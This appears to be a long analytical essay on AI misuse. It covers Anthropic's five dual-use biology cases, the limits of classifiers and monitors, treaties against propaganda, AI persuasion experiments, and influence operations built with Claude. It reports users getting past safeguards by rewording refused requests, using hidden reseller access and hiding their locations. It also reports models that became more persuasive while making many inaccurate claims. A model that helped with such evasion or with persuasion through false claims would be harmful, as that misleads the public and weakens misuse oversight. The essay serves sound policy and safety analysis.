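A trial participant in 2025 had to know what to ask a model, judge the answer and carry it out. Newer models can also act as agents that help people use specialised biological software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that these agents can choose a program, explain how to use it and translate its inputs and outputs into plain language. The Forum, which helped to fund the laboratory trial, stresses that agents could lower the barrier just by reducing the expertise needed to use existing tools, without advancing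 biology. An agent cannot do a novice's bench work, though one connected to an automated laboratory might be able to work without the novice.

Anthropic's own statements changed over the same period. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, or give novices enough help to do so. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty. The rating for known weapons took the model's safeguards into account, so it does not measure what the model could do without them.

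By September Anthropic was less sure. It still held that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but for its current models it wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic had lost its evidence that the new models were safe, which is a weaker finding than showing that they were dangerous, but enough to justify precautions when the possible harm is so large.

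That statement concerns skilled users, whom the laboratory trial did not test. The same model might help experts more than novices because experts can reject wrong answers and ask better questions, though they also need less help. Finding out would require large trials with experts, but the published laboratory evidence is mostly about beginners.

### Model safeguards for biology

Anthropic protects its models at two main levels. Weaker models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and outsiders have a channel for reporting flaws. More capable models also have classifiers that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers, vets customers who need an exemption, and guards the model weights against theft.

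The laboratory trial ran without these classifiers, so it measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues report that most novices in their study had little trouble getting dual-use information from models with safeguards in place.

For a long time, the classifiers were meant only to stop novices from recreating known weapons. They left ordinary research alone, including much that would also help a weapons programme. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began to restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions. Nearly all the biologists who ask are honest, and the wider restrictions mean that more of them get refusals.

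### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases the company found in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. None of the scientists used Fable 5 or Anthropic's other most capable models.

| Work | What raised suspicion | Peaceful explanation | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
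| **1.** Grant application to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily and resists immunity | Civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| **2.** Study of how an animal virus might adapt to mammals | The researcher hid their identity, and the group probably had samples of the virus | Spotting a natural pandemic strain early | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
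| **3.** Grant application on how some viruses disable immune defences | A hidden reseller account, and a state-linked laboratory with access to live viruses | The plan was to weaken the virus | Let it through |
| **4.** Collection of natural toxins and a program for designing new ones | State support, in a country where outside assessments had raised concerns about the same class of toxins | New painkillers and antidepressants | Mostly let it through |
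| **5.** Redesign of toxins by computer for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Mostly medical aims | Mostly let it through |

The amount of help varied widely. In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the weaker models had mainly provided clerical help with data and study design. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. This saved perhaps several weeks of work for a scientist who could have written it anyway, but it may add little to what the laboratory can do.

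The classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them, but the last three cases show how narrow that design was. Knowing how a virus defeats the immune system is equally useful for weakening the virus and strengthening it. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot allow the good uses of such knowledge while blocking the bad ones, because it cannot reliably detect a user's intent.

### Why Anthropic did not allege intent

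Nobody in these cases asked for a weapon. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the first project "was meant to be weaponised", but that such research at a military institution was concerning. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic chose to be cautious because missing a real weapons effort could have severe consequences.

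Much of the secrecy that might suggest harmful intent has an innocent explanation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there must hide their location to use it for anything, including a cancer study. The request for vague progress reports in the fifth case is harder to explain this way, though a national programme might keep the toxins it studies confidential to protect unpublished results.

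The scientists may not have known the purpose either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If an investigator asked such a researcher about the work's purpose, an honest answer would be as misleading as a lie. Anthropic therefore described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. It also withheld the names of their institutions and countries because exposure could endanger them.

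Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's account before its release, went further than Anthropic, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber may know things that Anthropic did not publish, but the published evidence does not show that the scientists were developing weapons. It supports Anthropic's more limited conclusion that state-linked scientists doing dual-use research want American models badly enough to break the rules to get them.

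A company can act against users without determining whether they are part of a weapons programme. Anthropic banned the users in the last two cases for using Claude from regions where it does not offer service, which was far easier to prove. A government accusing another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention has no easier violation to cite instead.

Google's one published case looks much simpler. Google published it on 8 September, two days before Anthropic, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). NTI describes the incident as a user trying to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. That is much clearer evidence of the user's intent, but not of their skill. Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful aim are often less sophisticated, since a capable team would know that companies are watching.

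### What the bans achieved

In the first case, the blocked request led investigators to a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the service, worked with partners to take down part of the network behind it, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

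The operator returned within days and within weeks was working on the service again under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through other companies that sold access to it. The service also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Meanwhile the research progressed, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

The bans did not stop the research, but they did some good, because a user whom Anthropic pushes onto a weaker model gets weaker help, as happened in the second case. If a rival's model is about as good and answers the question, however, the refusal delays the user by only a few minutes. How well one company's safeguards work therefore depends on which questions other companies' models will answer, and no company can do much about a model that anyone can download.

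### Looking for ten people in a million

The false alarms that would burden a search for hidden weapons laboratories are even more of a problem when an AI company searches its users. Suppose that the company has a million users, of whom ten mean harm. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds nine of the ten, and flags about 1,000 innocent people along with them. The chance that a flagged user is guilty is then:

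9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flags are false. Catching all ten would add only one correct flag, and the thousand false ones would remain. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only nine innocent users in the million, so its false-positive rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold.

Even a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent per user is hard to achieve, because every message is another chance for error. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Someone who sends 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A biologist who used the AI heavily would therefore look more suspicious than one who rarely used it, just from sending more messages.

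A flag therefore justifies a closer look at a user but is a poor reason for a ban. Suppose investigators examine all 1,009 flagged users, clear 99 per cent of the innocent ones, and continue to suspect eight of the nine guilty ones. About eighteen people remain, ten of them innocent, which is few enough to investigate one by one.

This second check only works if it uses new information. A vaccine researcher's questions will look just as alarming on a second reading, so someone has to find out who is asking and where the work will take place. In the first of Anthropic's cases, the classifier flagged the content, and the link to a military institute helped convince the company that it needed a full investigation.

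Investigators can also start with a smaller group in which misuse is more likely. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. This approach wastes much less effort than searching through a million users, but it would miss a lone attacker with no institutional ties, and it puts scientists under suspicion because of where they work.

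### What a provider sees, and who can check it

A company that runs an AI model can see some things that an inspector almost never could. An inspector arrives after a laboratory exists and looks at equipment, samples and records that its owners have had time to tidy. The company may see the first idea, the rejected drafts and the questions the scientist was too embarrassed to ask a colleague. In the fifth case, for example, a reader of the finished progress reports would have found vague descriptions of toxins, but Anthropic could see the researcher asking for them to be vague.

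Anthropic expects AI providers to learn more and more about threats that governments cannot see. This could be especially valuable against biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. But providers must keep records of their customers' conversations and sometimes read them, and drug companies have the same reasons to dislike this as they had to dislike inspections.

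Anthropic also sees only the part of a project that someone enters into Claude, and nothing that the same person asks another company's model. It could infer from data files that the researcher in the second case probably had access to the virus, but it could not check in person. An inspector with the right to enter the building could answer questions like this, which chat records alone cannot settle.

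Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic reports. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking meaningful questions. The complaint has some merit, because without the names, countries and organisms, no outside scientist can judge whether Anthropic understood the research. Weber and another former official, Susan Monarez, saw the account before publication, but reading it is not the same as examining the company's records.

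Anthropic also has its own interest in publicizing these cases. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Stories about dangerous users can make its models look powerful and its staff vigilant, and they support its case for keeping certain countries out. Anthropic chose the five cases as examples and did not publish how many innocent biologists its investigators looked at to find them, so readers cannot tell from them how common such misuse is.

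But some of what Anthropic published is embarrassing. Its newest Opus model wrote a questionable grant application in an hour, its classifiers let three of the five projects through, and a banned operator came back within days. A company that was only advertising would probably have left these details out, so they make the account more believable, though they do not replace an independent check.

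A government agency or an outside reviewer bound to secrecy could do such a check without Anthropic publishing everything. They could examine the original conversations and a random sample of the flags that investigators dismissed. Publishing all the evidence would let many more people test Anthropic's judgement, but it could expose innocent scientists and show future users what to hide.

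## Treaties that tried to limit propaganda

An influence operation needs no uranium, nerve agent or germs, so inspectors would have no material to weigh or sample. Governments have still tried to limit such operations by agreement, starting in the 1930s with radio, which let a station in one country broadcast directly to people in another in their own language.

### The broadcasting convention of 1936

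The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, treated hostile news as a cause of war. Its members spoke of "moral disarmament", the idea that states would not give up weapons while the press and radio stirred up hatred between them. *Collaboration of the press in the organisation of peace* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 2024) traces the radio treaty to a League resolution of September 1931. 28 states signed the treaty in Geneva on 23 September 1936.

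Parties to the treaty made four main promises (League of Nations, 1937). Each would stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people in another member country to act against that country's internal order or security. It would allow no broadcasts that incited war against another member. It would stop harmful statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false, and correct any that were broadcast. It would also make sure that stations checked their international news, especially in a crisis. Governments were to instruct their own stations to follow these rules and write similar clauses into the licences of private stations.

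The treaty created no body to monitor compliance. A government that objected to a broadcast could complain through diplomats and then go to arbitration or an international court.

Anyone with a receiver could have heard a violation, and listening exposed no factory or military base, so radio avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman think defeats most arms control. But it was hard to prove that a broadcast broke the rules. Under the third promise, a government had to show that a statement was false, that the broadcaster should have known this, and that the statement was likely to harm "good international understanding". A broadcast could break the first promise without being false, since an accurate report of a massacre might well incite people against the government that had carried it out.

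Some signatories kept open the option of blocking propaganda themselves. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right to stop illegal propaganda by all possible means if the treaty's procedure proved too slow.

### Who stayed out and who left

The states that most worried the others did not join. Italy played a prominent part in the conference but withdrew its delegation the day before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936) does not list Germany, Japan or the United States among the participants. The treaty took effect on 2 April 1938, about three weeks after Germany annexed Austria, one of the signatories.

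Britain joined, but it wanted to keep its own propaganda. In July 1937 a member of parliament asked whether the treaty would prevent foreign-language broadcasts made to counter hostile ones. Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, replied that it would not, because most of the promises applied only between members and the rules on accuracy banned false statements of fact, not propaganda (Hansard, 1937). The BBC began broadcasting in Arabic six months later.

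Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union and some of its allies joined the treaty as several Western countries left. The United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, a record of the treaty's members, shows that the Soviet Union ratified in 1982, 46 years after signing. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed in 1984 and 1985. Over the same few years, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France explained that the treaty seemed incompatible with its new broadcasting law. The others may have left because a treaty against inciting foreign listeners had become more useful to the Soviet bloc, which several Western stations targeted.

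The Soviet Union also refused to let other members take it to court without its consent, so they had no way to settle a dispute with it unless it agreed. The treaty still formally binds more than 40 states. Nordenstreng and Seppä judge the treaty "too little too late". That is fair for the 1930s, but an earlier treaty with the same wording would still have lacked an agreed way to decide what was forbidden.

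### The ban on war propaganda

Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty with 173 parties, reads: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The article defines neither "propaganda" nor "war".

Aswad (2023) describes how the rule was negotiated in *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*. The Soviet Union and its allies were its main supporters, and often aimed their proposals at the Western press. Western governments feared that the rule would become an excuse for censorship. Several negotiators proposed a clearer rule limited to incitement, but the others did not accept it. In 1961 the UN's members adopted the text by 53 votes to 21, with nine abstentions. The United States, Britain and most of western Europe voted against it.

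Many of these states later joined the covenant but limited what they accepted under Article 20. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists 17 of them, including the United States, Britain and all five Nordic countries. Finland refused to apply the rule because it might endanger freedom of expression. France accepted it only for wars that break international law and said its existing laws were adequate.

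In 1983 the UN committee that monitors the covenant narrowed the rule for all member states. It said the ban covers propaganda that threatens or results in aggression contrary to the UN Charter, but not advocacy of self-defence. This definition is better, but governments that start wars usually call them self-defence.

The rule also relies on each state to enforce it at home, so a government that starts a war decides whether to prosecute its own supporters for promoting it. Russia told the committee in 2019 that its law banned calls for aggressive war, and three years later it invaded Ukraine. The committee can criticise a state but cannot issue binding decisions.

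Countries can act against foreign propaganda once it reaches them. In March 2022 the European Union suspended the broadcasts of two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik. RT's French branch sued and lost in the EU's General Court. The court held that Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bans propaganda for war, covers repeated statements in support of an ongoing illegal war, especially from an outlet that the aggressor controls. Free-speech experts from the UN and regional bodies objected that Russia would cite the EU's ban to justify more censorship of its own. Legal scholars criticised the court for ignoring Article 19 of the covenant, which protects freedom of expression.

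The EU could ban RT because RT was openly a Russian state outlet and needed access to European audiences. The ban denied it that access and did not require Russia's cooperation. A similar ban would be much harder to apply to a network of accounts whose owner was unknown.

### "Information war" in the 2009 agreement

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a regional group that Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. In 2009 its members signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which covers both attacks on computers and the spread of ideas. It defines "information war" as a confrontation between states that may involve damaging information systems, undermining political and social systems, or "psychologically manipulating masses of the population" to destabilise a country.

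This describes a serious influence operation reasonably well, but the agreement's list of threats is much broader. It includes information harmful to another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex gives the example of information that distorts the picture of a state's political system or its foreign and domestic policy. The source may be a government, an organisation or one person, so a government could treat a foreign journalist who reports on its corruption as a threat by calling the report distorted.

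The definition of an information weapon is just as broad, covering any information technology, tool or method used for information warfare, which could include a printing press or an AI model. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose, but the quantity of a chemical helps to show what it is for. The number of posts would not distinguish a foreign operation from an ordinary election campaign, because both try to reach as many people as possible.

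The members promise not to carry out information attacks on one another, but the agreement gives them few ways to check compliance. They can withhold information if disclosing it might harm their national interests, and they settle disputes by consultation. Much of the text covers cooperation, including jointly monitoring and responding to threats. The agreement therefore works better as a pact among governments that distrust outside information than as a way to restrain rivals.

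### The dispute at the United Nations

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Western governments mostly want the talks to cover computer and network security. Russia, China and Iran also want them to cover harmful content, which Western governments see as an opening for censorship. After a long series of temporary groups, all 193 UN members agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

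Governments from different blocs have raised concerns about disinformation at UN cybersecurity talks. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) reports that Nigeria, speaking for the African states, warned that disinformation was damaging countries recovering from conflict, and Egypt agreed. The EU and the United States raised threats to elections. But governments disagreed about whether the talks should cover disinformation at all, and China complained that others were politicising the subject when they assigned blame for cyber incidents.

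The larger dispute is over whether the rules should be binding. UN members have agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Western governments want to put these into practice and consider existing international law sufficient, while Russia wants a new treaty. In March 2026, the UN's new cybersecurity forum could not adopt an agenda. Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to mention gaps in the law and possible new obligations, which the EU saw as an attempt to reopen what members had already settled (Binding Hook, *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides*, 2026).

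The forum held its first full session in July. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that supports a UN convention on information security. Iran asked the forum to address disinformation and "cognitive operations", and objected that earlier reports had left out threats it had named. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows how far apart the two sides' definitions are. Iran accused the United States and Israel of operations that included removing social media accounts associated with Iran, but a platform might describe the same removal as a defence against propaganda.

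The forum is very unlikely to produce a binding rule on harmful information soon, because it decides by consensus and either camp can block the other. UNODA scheduled the first meetings of the forum's two working groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. Governments' suggested topics for the groups, submitted in March, included ransomware, critical infrastructure and supply chains, but apparently not propaganda.

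### Why rivals keep the tool

Even a clear definition of propaganda would not be enough to make a treaty work if governments wanted to keep using it. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all ran radio stations for foreign audiences. The United States presented Radio Free Europe as a private venture, while the CIA secretly paid for it until the early 1970s.

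Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who work for Dutch and Australian defence research bodies, think AI will probably be widely used in information operations, both offensive and defensive. They propose AI systems to counter foreign campaigns by removing accounts or exposing hostile actors before they strike. Dawson, Khan and Nartey (2025) argue in *Weaponising the mind* that democracies without a doctrine for psychological operations risk losing influence to their adversaries. These are researchers' proposals, not government policy, but they suggest that a general ban would meet resistance in democracies too.

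Inspections would also be unusually intrusive. To tell a foreign operation from a sincere political movement, an inspector might need to know who paid for a message, who wrote it and who they had talked to. A newspaper would have to expose its sources, and a social media company its users' private messages. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, propaganda combines low distinguishability with high integration, so a broad treaty would fall in the dead zone.

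### Could a narrower rule work?

Negotiators could ban particular acts, such as interference in vote counting, rather than opinions. A foreign government has no lawful reason to alter another country's election results, so the act is easy to define. The victim can check its own machines and recount paper ballots without sending inspectors abroad. Such a ban would not stop a foreign campaign from persuading people that an honest count was rigged, which might do almost as much damage.

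Another is covert impersonation, in which a government poses as citizens or organisations of the country it wants to influence. A ban would depend on who was speaking, not on whether the message was true or harmful. Russia could still broadcast its views under its own name, but it could not run a fake local newspaper in Ohio. Negotiators would have to settle hard cases, such as a real local journalist who secretly takes foreign money, but this standard would still be far clearer than "good international understanding".

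A violation would leave evidence in payment records, log-ins and reused equipment, but private companies would hold much of it. Investigators can sometimes trace hidden operators. In 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware group for an attack on Tonga's health ministry the year before. That case involved criminals, and linking an operation to a government is harder. The Dutch delegate told the UN forum in July that states increasingly use proxies to deny involvement. Iran listed "fabricated attribution" among the threats it wanted the forum to address. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence methods to persuade other governments, and the same problem has discouraged challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

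Attribution would not need to succeed every time. Suppose that investigators have only a 10 per cent chance of tracing any one operation, and that the chances are independent. A government that runs twenty operations then has an 88 per cent chance of being caught at least once:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the penalty for being caught is losing the deal, each side must also want to keep the deal. A narrow rule would give Western governments some protection for their elections, but it would do little about the open foreign criticism that Russia and China most want to restrict. Iran's complaints about manipulated platforms suggest that the two camps share some interest in a ban on impersonation. But the 1936 treaty is a discouraging precedent even for a narrow rule. Cranborne read its accuracy rules as banning only false statements of fact, and Germany and Italy still stayed out.

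## AI persuasion: experiments, detected campaigns and the dispute over catastrophe

The diplomats who tried to limit propaganda mostly assumed it was powerful and argued about what to forbid. Researchers can now measure some of that power by having thousands of people talk with an AI model and recording how much their opinions change. AI companies can also observe some influence operations as they develop on their services. Models are very persuasive in experiments, but most of the campaigns that Anthropic has described reached few real people.

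### The experiments of 2025

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

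A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points towards its side, while one told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. These points measure agreement on a scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone agreed a little more or that a few people reversed their opinion.

Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking with one of them, GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

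Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The model had more effect on people who had opposed its candidate than on existing supporters. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points, perhaps because fewer voters had a settled view.

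Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbot experiments measure support for a candidate instead, so their larger numbers don't show that chatbots change more votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23, for example, will still vote for Trump.

### What raises persuasion, and what it costs in accuracy

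Larger models are more persuasive, but how a model is refined after its main training run can matter more than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and the predictor chose one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers infer that groups with little computing power could build highly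 persuasive models. But the predictor was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a larger one.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving a model a person's opinions, age, politics and similar details added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will win people over by tailoring every argument to them, but a covert operator might still use personal details in other ways, such as to choose whom to approach.

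The number of facts mattered much more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against human fact-checkers, rated only 81 per cent of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a model with every setting at its most persuasive would move people by 16 points, or by 26 if they were initially opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly a third of them inaccurate.

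The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A rule requiring models to be truthful would be worth having, but it might not make them much less persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this established whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in almost 19,000 conversations, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders.

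| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, and a vote on which issues to argue | 8.3 |
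| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to use information | About 13 |

The AI models' advantage came from speed. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

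This matters for influence operations because most social media posts are short, and at that length AI probably loses most of its advantage over a skilled human writer. An operator who uses AI still gets something close to an elite debater's ability, at very low cost, on every account the platforms fail to remove.

The models also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI model gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

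One conversation can still have a small effect on people's opinions months later. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions once more. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

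### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign may not need to change anyone's opinion if it can get its existing supporters to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The study measured the share of people who signed, rather than an opinion score, and a conversation with the AI raised that share by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

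The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The information-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Most other experiments measure only opinions, so they could miss an operation that turns sympathisers into protesters.

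Signing a petition takes a minute and carries far less risk than joining a riot or refusing a vaccine. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to actions with higher stakes.

### From a paid chat to an election

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with a stranger or a machine and were paid for their time. In the comparison with human experts, half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A voter at home can end the chat after the first message and will also hear from the other side.

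The participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature's press release. People targeted by a covert campaign would not know this and might be less on guard. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, so secrecy may increase persuasion less than one would expect.

The main difference is reach. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in 200 to have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each of those voters moves by 12.9 points, the electorate's average moves by 0.06 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.01 points remain after several months. Doubling its audience would help the campaign as much as doubling its persuasiveness, and the audience is usually easier to increase.

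Chatbot persuasion could have a much larger effect for someone who already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. A company that controls a popular chatbot, or a government that controls the company, could tilt its answers without luring anyone into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could shift power to its suppliers, who decide which positions their models promote. If one voter in five used such a chatbot for political questions, the immediate effect in the example would be forty times as large.

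### How the Breakout Scale rates a campaign

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse, which includes the five biology cases, also describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to judge how far an operation's content has spread.

The scale has six categories. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. The operations Anthropic put in Category Two used several platforms, but their content did not spread beyond their own accounts and outlets. Anthropic found content from Category Three operations on several platforms and, in some cases, on outside channels. Its only Category Four case reached people every day through a local radio station, and other local news outlets repeated the material. Anthropic wrote that it would have needed evidence of broad public attention or an effect on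 policy to rate one of the Category Three operations higher.

Of the eight rated operations, one was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three in Category Three, one in Category Four and none in the top two categories.

The scale is useful because it tracks where content appears, which outsiders can often check. It does not measure whether anyone believed the content, and it is only a rough guide to audience size. Anthropic put a one-man fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

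### A Malaysian election platform

One of the Category Two operations was a commercial product. Anthropic linked it to a technology company in Istanbul, which advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations and sold access to clients. The operation mainly targeted Malaysia.

The operator used Claude to build almost the whole system. One part combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. Another ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, which behaved normally at first so that the platform would not notice them. The operator also had Claude rewrite real news for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which carried stories from Russian and Chinese state media without naming their source. Claude refused several requests, including one involving a document it had identified as political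 defamation, but the operator reworded them and carried on.

The measured reach was small, and Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread into real communities. The operator's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Even if accurate, they would be weak evidence of reach, because the system let clients choose how many artificial views each account should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

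Ten years ago, a system like this would have needed a team of programmers and writers. AI removed much of that cost, but the fake accounts still talked mostly to each other, so the client may have been deceived more than anyone else.

### Iran's propaganda offices

Anthropic also banned three accounts whose users worked within or on behalf of Iranian state propaganda institutions. Claude is not available in Iran, so they used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but they told Claude where they worked.

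They used Claude mainly to produce operating manuals, campaign plans, fictional personas and target lists, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Claude also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, and one plan called for twenty languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND to make the claims more believable.

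One of the three operations, in the city of Mashhad, already had dozens of activists and paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic saw material on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and on other platforms, and rated the three operations together as Category Three. This was more than the Malaysian system achieved, but much of the audience Anthropic could observe was in Iran and probably already agreed with the message. The petition experiments suggest that such an audience can still be worth addressing if the aim is to get people to act.

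### The campaigns that reached people

The Category Four operation had the widest reach of those rated, and its most important asset was a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which sounded like a local station to listeners. Research cited by Anthropic says Russia's Wagner Group created the station in 2017. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic concludes that content had the widest real reach where state media distributed it on radio and television.

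In these cases AI supplied labour, but audiences were still hard to reach. Operators who had a station could use AI to fill more airtime, while those without one produced a lot of material that hardly anyone read. A French advertising agency, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most drew little visible engagement.

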